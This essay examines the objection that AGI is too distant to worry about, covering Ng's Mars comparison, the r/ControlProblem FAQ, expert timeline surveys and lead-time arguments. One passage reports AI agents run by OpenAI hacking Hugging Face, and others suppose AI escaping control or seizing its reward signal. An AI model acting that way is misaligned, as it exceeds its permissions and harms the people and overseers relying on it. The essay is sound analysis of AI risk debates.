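# The objection that AGI is too far away to worry about, and the r/ControlProblem FAQ's reply

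## What the objection says and how the FAQ answers it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Some researchers believe that AGI could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and that work to prevent this should start well before anyone builds it. A common objection is that AGI is too far away to worry about. Its best-known form comes from Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who helped start the Google Brain project. In 2015, he compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

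Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The control problem is how to build very capable AI that does what people want and stays under their control. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives a crude example of an AI whose only goal is to get rid of cancer. It could achieve this quickly and completely by launching the world's nuclear missiles and killing everyone.

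r/ControlProblem is a forum about this problem on Reddit, a website made up of user-run discussion boards. It has a FAQ, a page of replies to common questions, and one of those replies concerns the objection that AGI is too distant to matter.

People who argue about how far away AGI is do not always mean the same thing by it. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, Kahn (2026) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition and reports that Huang, who runs Nvidia, told a podcaster in March 2026 that AGI was already here. Ng uses the strict definition given above. In his newsletter letter *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he complains that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually do so by "setting a much lower bar".

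### The Mars comparison

Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu in February 2015, when a reporter asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In the interview, which appears on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in hundreds of years people might live on Mars and pollution might be killing them, which would make the problem pressing, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

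The reporter had asked whether Ng expected sentient AI within forty years. He gave no date, but he explained why he thought human-level AI would be hard. Translation software like Baidu's had been trained on more matched English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet it still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of that. Ng concluded that human learning must work very differently, and that matching it would take "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

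Ng gave his technical reasons that September in an interview with Harris (2015), *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*. Almost all the money in AI came from supervised learning, in which people give a program many examples of an input with the right output attached (an email, and whether it is spam) and the program learns to supply the output itself. Ng thought this form of learning was far too narrow to justify fears of superintelligence. Methods for learning from data without the answers attached were still rudimentary.

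The 2016 version, an answer on Quora, is blunter. In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng wrote, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He saw no realistic path from existing methods to AI that threatens humanity, because supervised learning is limited by the supply of labelled data. He thought other forms of learning might bring a breakthrough, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". He argued that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" when they should be preparing for job displacement.

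The remark about breakthroughs conflicts with the rest of the argument. If nobody can predict when the missing ideas will come, nobody can say that they are hundreds of years off. Ng partly conceded this in 2015, when he qualified his "hundreds" and "thousands" with "I don't know". His technical argument is also out of date. It relied on a shortage of labelled data, but today's language models get most of their ability from predicting the next piece of unlabelled text. One of his two stated reasons for thinking AGI remote therefore stopped holding within a few years, though this doesn't prove that AGI is close.

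It is also unclear who Ng thinks should stay away from the problem. In the first interview he was explaining his own choice of work. At a conference in March 2016 he repeated the Mars line but added, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), "I don't object to people starting committees to study this", though he did not want to sit on one. The Quora answer goes further and treats policymakers' attention as a misuse of resources. One can accept that a busy engineer at Baidu had better things to do and still reject the claim about everyone else.

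### Four claims packed into one

Ng's comparison is memorable partly because it runs several claims together:

1. AGI is far off.
2. Nobody can do anything useful about its dangers yet.
3. Attention is better spent on the harms of present AI, such as lost jobs.
4. So people should not work on the dangers of AGI now.

Each of the first three can be true while the others are false. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of objections to the idea that AI is dangerous, also lists them separately, as "Too Far", "Short Term AI Concerns over AGI Safety" and, in a different category, "AI Safety Can't be Done Today".

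The distance of AGI is not enough reason to leave it alone. Someone certain that AGI is a century away would still have reason to begin safety work now if that work might take a century, just as parents save for a newborn's education eighteen years ahead. The objection needs a further premise, and Ng gives one in the second claim of his sentence, where he says the danger is so distant that he does not know how to work on it.

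The objection depends more on that second claim than on the distance. If no research done today could help, then it is a waste whether AGI is five years away or five hundred. If some of it could help, distance makes the work less urgent, perhaps by a lot, but does not rule it out. The computer scientist Michael Littman made the second claim in 2015. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote him as saying that designing safety mechanisms at that stage was "like trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". His view is compatible with believing that AGI will arrive next decade.

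The third claim is about priorities, and Ng has held to it more steadily than to any date. Weeks before the Mars interview, he told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that talk of killer robots was "an unnecessary distraction" from technology's effect on work, and gave the example of 3.5 million American truck drivers. He made a stronger charge at Stanford's business school in 2017, saying that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash job displacement, which Silicon Valley ought to own up to (Lynch, 2017).

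This counts against work on AGI only if the two causes compete. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that many technical problems matter for both present and future AI, so nobody has to choose. That seems right about much of the research. For example, a method for getting a system to do what its user meant is useful at any level of capability. The reply is less convincing about politics, because a legislature has limited time for AI, and time spent on extinction can't be spent on retraining truck drivers.

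### The FAQ's reply, and a similar one from 2016

The authors of the r/ControlProblem FAQ make three moves against the objection. They cite surveys of experts, they stress how uncertain forecasts of AGI are, and they hold that safety research must begin before AGI exists. (This account works from that outline and did not consult the page's wording.)

The FAQ answers the claim that AGI is far off with surveys and an appeal to uncertainty. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, but AI researchers as a group have tended to give dates within decades. The appeal to uncertainty is that, even if AGI is not near, nobody is justified in being very confident that it is remote. These two replies conflict slightly. If forecasts of AGI are as unreliable as the second reply requires, the experts' forecasts are unreliable too, and the surveys can show only that the long timeline is disputed.

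The FAQ's third argument challenges the step from "far off" to "not now" without disputing the date. If the research takes many years, a long wait is no reason to put it off. But this does not by itself refute the claim that nobody can do anything useful yet. Littman could agree that airbags ought to exist before the first crash and still deny that anyone can design one before there are cars. Answering him requires evidence that early research produces results people can use later.

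None of the FAQ's three points addresses the claim that present harms deserve attention more than AGI does, so a reader worried about jobs could accept the whole reply and still worry about them.

Alexander's separate *Superintelligence FAQ* contains a similar but fuller reply. One of its questions is whether it is "sort of early to be worrying about this kind of thing", given that AIs are not yet as smart as rats. Alexander begins his answer with "Maybe." He cites Ng's Mars line, wrongly placing Ng at Facebook, and counters it with a survey in which leading AI scientists on average expected human-level AI as early as 2040. But his main argument is about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI would go from below human level to far above it.

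Alexander uses an invented scale of intelligence, which he warns is not how IQ works. It first puts the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200, with AI gaining two points a year. AI reaches the average human in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, so people have fifty years to work alongside it, test it and build institutions around it. Alexander concedes that there would then be "little point in planning now". But he argues that the scale is wrong. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, and the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein needed no further evolution. He therefore moves the average human to 98 and Einstein to 100. At the same two points a year, AI goes from the average human to Einstein in one year and reaches superintelligence about five years later.

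Alexander accepts Ng's conclusion if AI progresses slowly through the human range of intelligence, but rejects it if progress is fast, even if that progress starts far in the future. This is a better argument than the survey because it still applies if AGI is far away. But it depends heavily on the comparison with evolution, and the time natural selection took to make a step is weak evidence of how long engineers will take to make the same one.

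Alexander also takes the Mars comparison literally. He supposes that Mars can hold 10 billion people and that a colony of 100 doubles every twenty years. He calculates that if the Martians start worrying only when the planet is 75% full, they will wait 458 years and then have six years left. His figures are slightly off, since the planet would be 75% full after about 523 years and full after about 532, leaving a little over eight years. The correction doesn't change his point that, under steady doubling, most of the growth comes at the very end.

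But the Martians have eight years only because they wait until their planet is 75% full to start worrying. If they started at 10%, they would have 66 years, and because their population doubles at regular intervals, they could predict centuries ahead when the planet would fill up. So the example counts against Ng only if advances in AI are harder to predict than population growth. Alexander thinks they are, and cites the board game Go. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol.

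The last part of Alexander's FAQ comes closest to the third point in the r/ControlProblem FAQ's reply. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "Philosophy With A Deadline" to say that people have argued for almost three thousand years about what morality requires, and someone now has to turn the answer into something a machine can use before superintelligence arrives. He does not say when that will be, and allows that it could be centuries away. He also lists problems that people could already work on in 2016: how a program that rewrites itself can check that the new version will keep the old goals, how designers can reward a learning system without teaching it to seize control of the reward signal, and how a machine can learn human values rather than the commands of one particular human. This list is at least a first answer to "I don't know how to productively work on that", though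 it does not show that anyone will make progress on the problems.

### Ng's case since 2023

In spring 2023, several hundred scientists and executives signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng responded with *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction", without mentioning Mars or hundreds of years. He also promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who disagreed. By the end of October he had done so, and he reported in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that their arguments were "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and came down to "it could happen".

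That December he put a number on his doubt. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* for a US Senate forum on AI, he broke the path to extinction over the next hundred years into steps and guessed at each. The chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and settles on a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000. The chance that other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100. The chance that it then gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together,

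1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000,

or one extinction in about a billion years.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, though he did believe the risk to be "vanishingly small". Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance of that step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. This matters here because an AI that has slipped past every other leading system is probably unusually capable, and so more likely than most to get hold of dangerous means. Raising the last two figures to 1 in 10 for that reason makes the answer a hundred times larger. The first figure is even less reliable, since Ng supports it with the good behaviour of the AI of 2023 and then applies it to a century. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, puts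 the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. That is a million times Ng's figure, for a tenth of the period. The two men disagree this much because they have different pictures of what AI is going to be like.

Ng's calculation includes no date for AGI, which makes it a different objection from the claim that AGI is far off. That claim only puts the danger later, so it weakens as years pass and forecasts move closer. Someone who believes the danger will most likely never come can watch AGI arrive without changing their mind. Huang is the clearest example. Six months after announcing that AGI was here, he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, according to Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. Neither a survey of AGI dates nor a reminder that forecasts are uncertain could change his mind. The FAQ's first two moves answer Ng's 2015 objection but not this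 one.

The Senate statement also differs from the Mars interview in proposing work to be done now on the dangers of advanced AI, which Ng once did not know how to work on productively. He asked Congress to fund government agencies to draw up realistic scenarios of AI catastrophe, work out the steps that would lead to each, and estimate their odds. He expected most of the worries to fail this test.

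Ng still says AGI is far away, though he now gives shorter timescales. In November 2025, in *Don't Believe The Hype!*, he answered an 18-year-old who feared that AI would leave nothing for people to do, writing that AGI was "still decades away or longer". He would not trust a leading language model by itself to order his lunch or screen job applicants, and one of his teams had needed a lot of custom work to build a decent screener. In February 2026 he told Fast Company that "we are closer than before, yet many decades away", as PYMNTS reports in *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. These forecasts are not quite comparable with the "hundreds" and "thousands" of years from 2015, because the earlier figures were for AI turning evil and the later ones are for AI matching human intelligence. But decades are well within the working lives of people now entering the field, which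 makes the Mars comparison much less convincing.

Ng has also proposed a test for AGI, which would at least give "far off" a meaning that someone could check. In his Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of work that the AI has not seen in advance, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking the calls, with feedback along the way. The AI gets a computer with a browser and Zoom, and passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

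In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Constantin (2026), *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was stoking them to get publicity and shape regulation. Ng had made a similar comment nearly two years earlier in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch, where he described takeover scenarios as based "less on science than science fiction". He also listed the incentives for spreading fear there, but cautioned that anyone's actual motives are hard to guess and that arguments on the substance carry the most weight. By that standard the charge about publicity adds little, since a company may have selfish reasons to warn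 of a real danger.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, expressed a similar view in October. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it is "very, very harmful" when it dominates public debate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects that digital copies of a brain-like system could pool what they learn and so improve exponentially. Jordan finds none of the steps in this argument credible, though he gives no date for AGI himself.

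The interviewer asked about an incident that summer in which AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jordan blamed it mainly on "bad engineering practices". He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He meant this as a rebuke to people who see the incident as a first sign of machines turning on humanity. But he was also complaining that a leading AI company had failed to control its systems, and engineers can act on that complaint no matter when AGI arrives.

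## How far away AGI is, according to surveys and forecasts

Ng's long timeline would not have seemed odd to AI researchers a decade earlier. In 2006, the organisers of a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked participants when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these figures alongside its own survey, conducted six years after the conference, which produced much earlier dates.

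### Where the 2040 figure comes from

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They received replies from 43 of 88 people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, 72 of 111 from two conferences on AGI, 26 of about 250 members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. In total, 170 of 549 people replied, or 31%.

Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. They were to assume that science would go on without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. (A median is the middle answer, so half the group gave a year before 2040 for even odds.)

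People who attend AGI conferences supplied 42% of the survey's replies, and they are more likely than most to think that AGI is coming. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts, and their median was 2050. In his FAQ, Alexander attributes a date of 2040 to leading AI scientists, but that matches the median for the whole sample. When Walsh asked a broader range of specialists almost the same question, the median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

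Müller and Bostrom also worried that doubters would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies, too few to settle whether doubters were underrepresented. They said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts and were not offering well-founded predictions.

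### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the Fellows of the AAAI, a learned society for AI researchers, when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded in MIT Technology Review that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat.

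The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), objecting that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell, one of the people warning about the danger, had himself ticked "more than 25 years" in the poll. The results also did not contradict Bostrom's, since more than half of the earlier respondents had thought it would take over 25 years to reach a 50% chance of even human-level AI. They noted that Etzioni could just as well have run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

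Their main point was that Bostrom's case never depended on AGI being near. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that his argument did not require AI to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and he thought the survey medians put too little probability on late dates. Similarly, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two writers who wanted more safety research said they both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to.

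Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and Etzioni's 25-year line was arbitrary. His top category groups someone who expects superintelligence in 2042 with someone who expects it in 3000. Dafoe and Russell had weaker evidence when they used Bostrom's survey to show that leading experts are worried. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave a chance of at least 15% that human-level AI would turn out badly, but only 29 had replied. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and repeated that claims about AI risk should rest on data, but he did not defend the 25-year line.

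If Dafoe and Russell are right, the case for safety research doesn't depend on surveys, which are useful in the FAQ only for answering people who are sure that AGI is far away.

### Three rounds with machine-learning researchers

A larger survey in 2016 avoided relying on AGI enthusiasts. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, without mentioning the subject in the invitation. They got 352 replies (21%). Their definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", including physical work. Averaging everyone's forecasts gave a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

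The 10% figure supports the FAQ's reply. Ng was talking about hundreds of years, but researchers in his own field estimated about a 10% chance of something more demanding than AGI within a decade.

But most experts in the same survey were closer to Ng than to the FAQ on how to prioritize work on alignment. Grace and colleagues showed respondents a short argument by Russell that a highly capable AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, which is a way of stating the alignment problem. About 70% thought it was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% said that working on it at the time was "less valuable" or "much less valuable" than working on other problems in AI. Only about 8% said it was more valuable.

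The answers don't show why respondents chose them. Some may have thought AGI was too distant, and others may have agreed with Littman that nobody could do the work yet. Respondents who chose "less valuable" didn't necessarily think the work was worthless. About half of those asked wanted society to give safety research in general a higher priority, and only 12% wanted a lower one.

The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022) and 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The 2023 round covered authors from six publication venues instead of two.

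| Year of survey | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Want safety research to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 70% |

A separate survey in late 2019 fits the early part of this pattern. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 524 of the 2,652 machine-learning researchers contacted (20%) replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all or almost all human tasks by 2060.

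The even-odds date hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Perhaps researchers learned something real from these systems, or were caught up in the excitement. The 10% date was nine years away in 2016, seven in 2022 and four in 2023, which means it moved later and then earlier.

Opinion on the value of alignment work shifted too. In 2022, 40% still rated it below other AI problems, but 27% rated it above them. In 2023, a majority (54%) called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, though respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. In the later journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) confirm that researchers had come to see the problem as more important, more urgent and harder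 than they did in 2016, so the 63% figure is partly out of date.

### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel about AI since June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, people whose past forecasts, mostly of geopolitical events, were unusually accurate. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. By comparison, the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers took 12 minutes.

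*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from the panel in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. These dates are for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they may be slightly later than its actual arrival.

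People who run AI laboratories give much nearer dates. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

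Different definitions of AGI explain part of the gap. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do, which is much easier than beating top professionals at everything. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Most professionals at the 90th percentile would fail that test, so an easier definition can't explain his disagreement with the panel. They disagree about how fast AI will improve. Hassabis knows more than most panellists about unreleased models, but he runs a company that benefits when people believe AGI is close.

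Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that today's main approach, training systems mostly on text, will lead to human-level AI. He argues that such systems won't learn to understand the physical world as people and animals do by living in it, and that machines will need a different design to do so. He doesn't think human-level AI is impossible, but his argument, like Ng's similar one in 2015, gives no indication of how long a new design will take to develop.

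### How the definition moves the date

Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test, in which an AI spends several days learning and doing remote work, to stop companies from claiming to reach AGI sooner by using an easier standard. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, he explains why he lets a judge choose the work. Developers tune their systems to fixed benchmarks because they know the questions, or similar ones, and a fixed set of questions covers only a narrow part of intelligence. Alan Turing's original test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in a text conversation, avoids that problem because the judges can ask whatever they like. But Ng objects that it measures how well a program fools people rather than whether it can do useful work. In the Loebner Prize competition, which ran Turing's test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges.

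Ng's new test requires the AI to do the work as well as a skilled person, but he does not say how many different jobs it must manage. An AI that only has to satisfy one judge, who picks call-centre work, could pass quite soon. If it has to satisfy every judge, including those who try hard to find a job it can't do, the standard comes close to the Forecasting Research Institute's and the date becomes years or decades later.

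All of the work in Ng's test also happens on a computer, so an AI could pass it without being able to wire a house. Researchers in 2023 expected it to take another 17 years before AI could do that. Such an AI would not meet the definition in the surveys of machine-learning researchers, which requires matching humans at every task. Ng could still call it AGI, because his definition covers only intellectual tasks.

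Legg's forecast and Ng's "many decades" could therefore both come true. An AI might match an ordinary person at most kinds of thinking in 2027 and still fail at some skilled jobs in 2050. So a claim that AGI is near or far off means little until the speaker says what the AI must be able to do. An AI may also become dangerous before it meets the strictest definition, since it could be very good at breaking into computers even if it were very bad at plumbing.

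### Why the dates are unreliable

The wording of a question can change forecasts of the same event by many years. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines outperforming people at every task. The others gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two forms should produce the same forecast, but the first put the 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two.

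An even larger gap appeared when the researchers asked about jobs instead of tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every *task*. This makes little sense, because machines that can do every task in a job can do the job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but suggest that thinking through particular occupations before answering the question about jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Because the two dates are so far apart, people can cite the survey both for and against the claim that AGI is too far away to worry about.

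The mix of people who answer also affects the result. In 2016, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave even odds of AGI within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave even odds within 74 years. People with strong opinions about AGI may also be more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this by comparing 406 respondents with 399 people who had ignored the invitation. Those who ignored it had more citations and longer careers on average, but neither predicted a person's timeline. This is reassuring, but the two groups may still differ in ways that don't show up on a CV.

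Self-selection is much stronger in surveys that anyone can join. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an open online exercise in which people forecast the AI results of 2025. The median participant expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. People who volunteer to forecast AI are hardly typical, even of AI researchers.

Experts also don't have a good record of predicting AI progress. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whatever year they are made. Some recent forecasts have instead underestimated progress. In one round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future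 of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one recent set soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute concluded that its experts were substantially underestimating progress.

Accurately predicting next year's benchmark scores would not show that a forecaster is right about when AGI will arrive, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's predictions were slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do whole jobs.

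Even individual forecasters change their minds a good deal. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* follows a set of them and finds that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

A forecast with a late median can also include a sizeable chance that AGI will arrive early. In the 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. That 10% is an average, so the typical researcher may not have believed it. If one researcher in five gives a 50% chance by 2027 and the other four give zero, the average is 10%.

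The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures show the same spread. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To drop the assumption, one can multiply by the 80% chance that it does arrive:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

This estimate is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people. It puts the panel's actual even-odds date for AGI some years after the usually quoted 2050, perhaps in the late 2050s, but still leaves about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039.

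## Why a distant date does not settle when to start

Deciding when to start preparing for AGI requires an estimate of how long the preparations will take, as well as a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Russell makes this point in reply to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. Russell expects that a worldwide emergency project would begin immediately, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to build.

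Russell also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas people are already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. Russell instead compares this to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat. Settlers could deal with overpopulation as it built up long after the landing, but they would suffocate on the first day unless somebody had solved the problem of air before launch.

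The asteroid is a weaker example than it looks, because astronomers could calculate the date of impact and engineers would know that they had to push the rock off its path. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how it will work. It may come early, which is a reason to start sooner, but people who start before they know the design may prepare for the wrong thing, which is a reason to hold back. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credits Russell with a closer comparison, in which people spot an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. Unlike with AGI, they know the arrival date, but they don't know what the aliens can do or what they want. It would still be odd to give the aliens no thought until year twenty-nine.

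### Lead time

Suppose AGI arrives in T years. Safety research has a lead time of L years, meaning that it takes L years to produce results anyone can use. If people wait W years before they start, they finish W + L years from now, and they are late if AGI has arrived by then:

P(late) = P(T ≤ W + L)

An invented forecast gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 30. The table shows the chance of being late under that forecast and under a second one in which every date is twenty years later.

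| Research starts | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 10, AGI 20 years later | L = 30, AGI 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| In 10 years | 30% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| In 20 years | 50% | at least 50% | 10% | 50% |

If the research takes ten years and AGI arrives twenty years later than expected, waiting ten years to start does no harm. But if the research takes thirty years, the later date makes no difference, and the last column is identical to the first. So the distance to AGI is a reason to wait only if it is long compared with the time the research needs.

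Being late more often is not always a good enough reason to start now, because waiting also saves something. It pays if

what waiting saves > [P(T ≤ W + L) − P(T ≤ L)] × D,

where D is the loss that timely research would have prevented. In the first column, waiting ten years raises the chance of being late by 20 percentage points. If D is worth 100 units, the wait has to save more than 20. D is usually much smaller than the whole catastrophe, since research that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth only a hundredth of the damage that the disaster would do. And if Littman was right that nobody can design airbags before there are cars, starting early doesn't bring the finish any closer, so waiting costs nothing.

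The philosopher Toby Ord used this kind of reasoning to decide whether to write a book. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including a year or more after publication. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that AI able to take over the world, if its goals were wrong, will arrive within those five years. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of having enough time. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

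### Hanson's case for waiting

The formula assumes that people choose how long to wait and never revise that choice. A sensible person would keep watching and start sooner if AGI seemed to be approaching. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, recommends roughly this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He expects AI to become a large part of the world and to eventually deserve a lot of effort. But he thinks people should normally wait until a problem takes a definite form, and that anyone who wants to start much earlier has to show why AI is an exception.

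Hanson argues that people who work on the problem later will know much more about it. Engineers check a nuclear plant by going through a particular design and asking what happens if this pipe bursts or that strut breaks, which they can't do with an abstract description of a power station. People also deal with car crashes by studying actual ones, which are small enough to learn from without losing everything. Hanson expects most problems with AI to be like this, with engineers learning from small failures what to fix before large ones happen.

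Early work also uses up resources that could do more good later. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson points out that money invested today will pay for far more analysis in the future. He also doesn't think it makes sense to build a research field early. He imagines people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had no idea what to study, and generations of researchers would have spent their careers on it before anyone needed the results.

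Hanson also worries that if the public hears for decades that AI is about to cause a disaster, it may pay no attention when the danger is real. Enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that the time has come to colonise space, and people have learned to ignore them.

Hanson still thinks some people should work on the problem, because somebody has to know enough to tell everyone else when to start. He thinks ten or a hundred people considering it in general terms might be enough. He also suggests a system to track progress, using expert judgments of which problems AI can and can't handle and data on how far employers have automated American jobs.

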